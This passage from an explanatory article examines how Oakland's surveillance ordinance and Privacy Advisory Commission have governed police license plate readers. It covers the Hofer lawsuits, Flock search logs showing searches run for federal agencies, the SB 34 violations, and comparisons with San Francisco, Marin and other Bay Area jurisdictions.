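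The guidance illustrates the equity principle with an example in which the Department of Transportation wants to put license plate readers on its parking enforcement vehicles. Before asking the council for money, the department takes an impact report and a use policy to the commission, as the ordinance requires. Because residents object to cameras that record constantly while the vehicles drive through marginalized communities, the department decides to turn the cameras on only in areas where parking violations occur, mostly commercial districts and neighborhoods with permit parking. It also gives anonymized data to the Department of Race and Equity, which checks whether the cameras affect some communities more than others.

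Turning the cameras off prevents reads that the city would otherwise have to protect and eventually delete, and the audit tests whether that was enough. The example leaves out how long the department keeps the data and whether police can see it. Both points came up when the commission reviewed the department's real proposal on March 11, 2019. Michael Ford of the transportation department said it kept the data for only 24 hours and told police only about stolen cars and those with several unpaid tickets. The commission unanimously supported the program. When it then resumed discussing the police department's readers, which did much the same thing but kept the data for months, it could not reach a decision.

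The council adopted the seven principles as city policy in March 2020, according to the City of Oakland's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* page. Departments are supposed to use them when writing their own policies. The students' draft contained no penalties and no private right of action, so enforcing the principles depends on someone asking whether a department has followed them.

In April 2023, the commission reviewed a new registry of rents and tenants. According to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2023), Hofer reduced the principles to a test of data minimization, meaning that the city should collect as little data as it needs and keep it for as short a time as possible. Much of the discussion concerned tenants' email addresses. One commissioner doubted that state law let the city demand them from landlords, though the city attorney's office thought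 it did. Others suggested sending information by mail or identifying tenants by number. Staff replied that they needed to tell tenants about their rights and that email was fast and cheap.

The commission took no vote and reached no clear consensus. By then it had little room to change the registry, which the council had created ten months earlier. The legislation already called for email addresses, and landlords had to submit their information by July.

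More recently, the commission has turned to the risk that the federal government could demand data the city already holds. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for February includes a proposal to review the city's records for exposure to federal executive orders, especially records from programs for immigrants and LGBTQ people. The students had anticipated part of this concern in an example where schools anonymize a survey of the languages children speak at home so that immigration authorities cannot use it to target neighborhoods.

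### Other cities and the sheriffs

The clinic also looked beyond Oakland in a 2021 white paper, in which its students compared local surveillance ordinances. EFF recommends the clinic's work on these laws to people drafting new ones. EFF has also compared the first 18 laws. It judges them as an advocate, having campaigned for several, but it identifies differences that affect how much power residents have. For example, New York City's law gives the public 45 days to comment on a proposed police technology but does not let the city council reject it.

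Exemptions for police are common. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, found only four jurisdictions whose laws covered every department without exceptions for certain law enforcement technologies and investigations. Four jurisdictions, possibly including some of the same ones, left out federal acquisitions, the route Crump had described in 2016.

The right to sue also varies. In Boston, as in Oakland, anyone can go to court over a violation. Under Berkeley's ordinance, a resident must first give the city written notice and can seek a court order only if the city has not fixed the problem within 90 days. This gives officials a chance to correct an honest mistake without the expense of a lawsuit. EFF objects that it also lets them ignore the law until someone threatens to sue.

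County sheriffs pose a different difficulty because voters elect them separately from the county board. Gandhi (2020), one of the students who presented the Privacy Principles, examines the issue in a law review note, *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology*. She considers whether law enforcement groups are right that sheriffs do not have to submit their use policies to county boards for public review. She thanks Crump for advice, but the note is her own work, not the clinic's. A state bill, SB 1186, would have extended the local ordinances' approach across California, but it did not become law.

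The legal argument concerns section 25303 of the state's Government Code, which requires county boards to supervise county officers but forbids the boards to obstruct a sheriff's investigations. It is hard to say whether a use policy would violate that rule. The policy limits how deputies investigate, but for a tool like a license plate reader it also governs data about people who are not under investigation. The question matters most in unincorporated areas, which have no city council and where the sheriff is the chief law enforcement officer. Gandhi writes that if the law enforcement groups are right, the limits on civilian oversight there would be unacceptable.

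## Does community oversight restrain the police?

Brian Hofer helped design Oakland's surveillance ordinance and has since sued the city twice, alleging that its police broke the rules on license plate readers. He and his nonprofit, Secure Justice, filed the first suit in September 2021, while he was still on the Privacy Advisory Commission. They accused the police of sharing license plate data in violation of the ordinance and of SB 34, the state law that limits sharing to California agencies. According to Briefly's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data*, a summary of reporting by the local news site The Oaklandside, the two sides settled in early 2024 and the police agreed to follow state law and their own rules. Because they settled, no court decided whether the police had violated the ordinance or SB 34.

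Hofer sued again in November 2025, after leaving the commission. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that he accuses the police of violating their revised rules "from the first day" those rules applied. He alleges that they shared data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and cites logs of "millions of searches by external agencies." He wants the court to stop Oakland from using license plate readers at all. The city had not responded publicly when he filed the suit, but its police had denied a similar accusation four months earlier.

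### What the search logs can prove

The denial was a response to a story in The San Francisco Standard, which had used a public records request to obtain logs of searches in Oakland's license plate database. The logs record each search and the reason the officer gave. Flock Safety supplies both the database software and the cameras. Federal agents cannot search the database directly, but Oakland gives access to dozens of other California agencies, and an officer at any of them can run a search for a federal agent who asks.

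According to the Standard, California police had searched Oakland's data more than 200 times on behalf of federal agencies. Wolfe (2025), in *Did OPD provide ICE with surveillance camera data?*, reviewed the same logs for The Oaklandside and confirmed that police in San Francisco and Fremont had repeatedly run searches to help the FBI. On April 23, 2025, someone at the California Highway Patrol ran a search and listed the reason as "ICE case."

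In its *OPD Response to San Francisco Standard Article* (2025), the Oakland Police Department called the story misleading and said that none of its members "was involved in this alleged sharing." That may well be true, but officers elsewhere ran the searches, using access that Oakland had given them.

The logs show that an agency ran a search and what reason it gave, but not whether the search found a car, whether the officer passed the result to a federal agent, or whether "ICE case" meant an immigration arrest. They also may not identify every federal search, because an officer can type a vague reason. The Markup (2025) found that some agencies with access to California license plate data gave vague reasons for most of their searches. The 200 searches were a tiny share of the more than one million that police ran in Oakland's system in about a year, but the logs don't show how many of the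 others were also for federal agencies.

Hofer told Wolfe that the city's privacy commission had never received some of these logs. The commission had therefore received less information through the ordinance's reporting than a newspaper got through a records request.

### A violation missing from the annual report

The police wrote in their annual report for 2025 that they were "not aware of any violations or potential violations" of their use policy. The report appears in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's agenda for June 2026. The commission voted 5–0 to send it to the city council with a finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe.

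Four weeks later, the police told the commission about a problem they had found in 2025, according to draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) for September. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among local, state and federal agencies, searched Oakland's data 374 times, and 226 of those searches were related to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The center had let another organization, the Western States Information Network, run searches on its behalf. The police concluded that some of the searches violated SB 34. They had cut off the center's access in November 2025 and later refused to restore it.

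The police deserve credit for finding the problem in their own audit and acting on it. But they cut off the center five months before they wrote that they knew of no violations. The report also omits the center from its list of agencies that received data in 2025, although the 2024 list includes it. The 2025 list may include only agencies that still had access at the end of the year.

The audit described in the annual report could not have caught such searches because it covered only Oakland's own staff. Police checked 496 searches by those staff and found that 98 percent listed a case or incident number and all listed a crime. For outside agencies, police relied on a form in which each agency promised to search only when it had a need and a right to know. According to the report, any search by an agency that had signed the form therefore complied with the policy, but the form is weak evidence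 of what the agency later searched for.

The commission responded by asking for more information in the next annual report. It had also lost members. The June agenda lists five commissioners, the minimum for a quorum, out of the nine that the city's rules provide for. In 2016, Crump doubted whether cities could find enough volunteers for this work, and that doubt now applies to Oakland too.

Journalists and residents can still request the logs, but they may wait a long time. The police received 16 public records requests about license plate readers in 2025, and by April 2026, when they wrote the report, they had not finished answering five of them. Four of those five were for network and organization audits, which are records of searches.

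### Nearly 300 cameras

In October 2023, the Oakland city council approved the use of a $1.2 million state loan for license plate readers. *Governor Newsom Announces Contract to Install 480 New High-Tech Cameras* (California Governor's Office, 2024) describes an April 2024 agreement between the Highway Patrol and Flock to put about 480 cameras in Oakland and on East Bay freeways. The council approved a use policy that July, and the cameras began operating that month. Police now have about 290 of them on light poles and other fixed sites across the city.

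Secure Justice estimates that the network makes about 48 million reads a month. The police count is higher, at 638.7 million in 2025, or about 53 million a month. Both figures are more than 400 times the early 2010s rate of roughly 110,000 a month. The cameras now make more reads in three days than Farivar's entire database contained.

Police delete most reads after 30 days, down from the six months the council allowed in 2022. This is a substantial concession to privacy, but at the 2025 rate the database still holds more than 50 million reads at a time. Flock Safety's *Oakland CA PD*, a public page about the city's system, lists about 1.45 million vehicles detected in 30 days. If that figure counts each vehicle once, the average vehicle appears about 36 times a month, compared with four times in the entire earlier database. Police can now follow a car's movements over the past month much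 more closely, though they can't look as far back.

In 2025, the police also asked to connect privately owned cameras to the system. The commission voted 4–2 against the policy they needed to do so, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Its members were concerned about immigration-related searches of Flock cameras and about searches that other cities had run in Oakland's system for federal agencies. Two commissioners resigned, and a council committee then split 2–2 on a new Flock contract, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*.

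The full council took up the contract anyway. KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reports that the council approved it 7–1 in December 2025 after four hours of discussion, with Carroll Fife dissenting. The two-year agreement, worth up to $2,252,500, would keep the existing license plate readers and add up to 40 cameras that can pan, tilt and zoom. The council waived competitive bidding, according to the City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*.

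Council members also added conditions. Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network* lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, a requirement that two people approve each new sharing agreement, and quarterly independent audits. The city must also invite bids from other companies within 18 months.

Eight months later, the city had still not signed the contract. In *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, August 24, 2026), a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer said the police had confirmed this. It is unclear whether the city has signed since. The Observer speculated that Oakland was using the cameras under an agreement with the Highway Patrol that lasts until 2027. The police report mentions a three-year agreement with Flock costing up to about $2.9 million, which may also explain why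 the cameras are still running.

The Observer reports that the new cameras and private feeds have not gone ahead without the contract. So far, an unexplained delay has held back the expansion more than the commission's vote has. The police have adopted some of the council's safeguards without waiting for the contract. Their April 2026 policy prohibits use of the data for immigration enforcement and requires two people to approve new sharing agreements. They have also drafted a stricter form for outside agencies, which must now promise to obey SB 34.

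### Do the cameras help solve crimes?

Oakland's police credited the cameras with helping them make 162 arrests in 2025, including 35 for robbery, 22 for carjacking, 19 for murder or manslaughter and 11 for human trafficking. Police also recovered about 50 guns. In one armed robbery, the suspects had switched their car's license plate, and investigators used earlier plate reads to identify the vehicle. They could not have done that if the cameras had discarded every read that didn't match a hot list, so the case supports keeping some reads for a while.

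The annual cost of $900,000 to $1.2 million is roughly $5,600 to $7,400 per arrest, not counting staff time. That would be good value for a murder case that police could not otherwise have solved. However, the figures come from outcomes that officers logged themselves, and they don't show which arrests would have happened without the cameras. The report also gives inconsistent counts of recovered vehicles, with 174 in one place and 25 in another. Much of the gap may be the more than 140 vehicles that police seized over sideshows (illegal street stunts).

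The cameras produced 1,099,837 hits in 2025, or about 0.17 percent of reads, close to Oakland's rate in the early 2010s. More than 620,000 were for stolen plates. Police keep the alerts for stolen vehicles and plates switched off because they have too few officers to respond. Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026) notes that one stolen car can set off many alerts as it passes different cameras, so the total greatly overstates the number of stolen cars. Oakland has largely stopped using the technology to catch car thieves through hot lists, which was its original and least controversial purpose.

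San Francisco's police claim more broadly that the cameras helped bring about a "historic drop" in violent and property crime. Mission Local (2026) quotes the claim but gives no independent evidence for it. Both cities installed the cameras in response to concerns about crime, and unusually high crime often falls again whatever the police do. Oakland's police describe the cameras as one part of a larger effort against violent crime. To isolate the cameras' effect, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar places or periods with and without them, and neither department's figures include such a comparison.

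### San Francisco, Marin and their neighbors

San Francisco also has a surveillance ordinance, and its police had similar trouble controlling who searched their data. Mission Local, citing figures from the Standard, reports that out-of-state agencies searched it 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025. In a letter to the police chief, ACLU and EFF (2025) objected that these agencies had direct access and had marked at least 19 searches as related to ICE.

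In June 2026, San Francisco's police announced that an audit had found another 299 illegal searches over a year. They came through the same regional center and partner organization as Oakland's. The users included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the Idaho state police. The partner organization's analysts reportedly did not know that California law prohibited the sharing. San Francisco's police said they were the first to discover the problem, but Oakland's had cut off the center seven months earlier. Oakland's commission discussed the matter two weeks after the announcement.

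The police chief said immigration agencies had not searched the data directly, but he could not rule out that they had obtained it from another agency. The Internal Revenue Service had agreed in 2025 to share other data with ICE.

San Francisco tightened its rules for Flock cameras in October 2026. Sturm (2026), in *San Francisco Tightens Flock Camera Rules, but Privacy Advocate Calls Changes ‘Performative’*, notes that similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches. The mayor and other officials still support the cameras, and the city must decide whether to renew its contract in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026).

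To settle a lawsuit, the sheriff of Marin County, north of San Francisco, had already agreed to end federal and out-of-state access to license plate data. EFF explained when announcing the settlement that it also binds later sheriffs. The Point Reyes Light, a local newspaper, has since uncovered extensive unauthorized searches of the county's data. Rios Mace (2026) reports in *Flock cameras under scrutiny* that on November 16 the county's new civilian oversight commission unanimously recommended that the sheriff stop using license plate readers immediately. The sheriff's response will help show how much influence such a commission has.

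Other local governments have reached different decisions:

| Place | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alameda County | Supervisors voted 3–2 in June to extend a Flock contract |
| Albany | The city rejected a replacement contract in September, days before its Flock contract ended |
| Richmond | The council scheduled a September vote on a $12 million contract with a different company |
| San Diego | Refugee and civil liberties advocates sued in September to shut down the city's Flock network |

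The Albany proposal would have reduced the number of cameras, but concerns about privacy and immigration enforcement prevailed (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). Alameda County supervisors approved an extension with Flock despite a continuing debate over data security (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). Richmond's plan would replace the company but keep the technology (KQED, *Richmond Could Be the Latest Bay Area City to Leave Flock Safety*, 2026). The San Diego plaintiffs want the cameras removed (Voice of San Diego, *Activists Sue City to Block Flock*, 2026). Changing vendors may solve a problem with one company's software, but it will not stop an officer with legitimate access from running a search for someone else.

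### Better enforcement, fewer cameras or fewer rules?

An early study, *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler 2020), was optimistic about surveillance ordinances. It found active oversight in seven of the 14 places. Four others were inactive, though they tended to be smaller and may have had little surveillance to review. Two laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what was happening in Nashville. Oakland, Davis and Santa Clara County had gone furthest, having approved purchases or use policies, required policy changes and completed annual reports.

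Fidler, a law professor, mainly measured whether governments followed the review procedure. It is harder to find out whether police followed the resulting rules. Five months after Fidler's article appeared, Hofer accused Oakland's police of ignoring their rules for years.

The later evidence gives some support to people who want to keep these laws and enforce them better. Oakland's retention period is much shorter than it was, and the public knows how many reads, hits and arrests the cameras produce. The Observer, which is critical of the cameras, credits the ordinance for this public information. Oversight is weakest in checking what outside agencies do with their access. An internal audit, a lawsuit and a newspaper's records request all drew attention to this problem, but the annual report to the commission did not. Independent audits could help if they cover outside agencies and the commission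 receives the full logs.

Hofer has come to doubt that any rules can control such a large network. "We're giving the illusion of oversight and guardrails here," he told Wolfe, arguing for smaller systems and separate databases. Other critics, such as Hidalgo, want cities to remove the cameras. They worry that official approval makes surveillance seem acceptable and helps it grow. For example, draft minutes show that in June 2026 the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission unanimously supported letting police share license plate data with the public works department and the city attorney to investigate illegal dumping, though police had defended the readers for years with examples of violent crime. But the public process also gives opponents regular chances to argue for ending a program, and in 2021 Oakland's commission recommended ending one.

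A third group thinks the restrictions get in the way of useful police work. Oakland's record offers little evidence that they have hindered its own officers, who kept using their old readers throughout the commission's long review and now have to choose a reason from a menu and enter a case number before each search. They switched off the stolen-car alerts because of a shortage of officers, not a privacy rule. The ban on sharing data outside California is a more serious obstacle. Some of the illegal searches in San Francisco were for investigations of homicide, kidnapping and the sexual assault of a minor, and enforcing the ban may deprive those investigators of leads. But that ban is state law and would still apply if Oakland repealed its ordinance.
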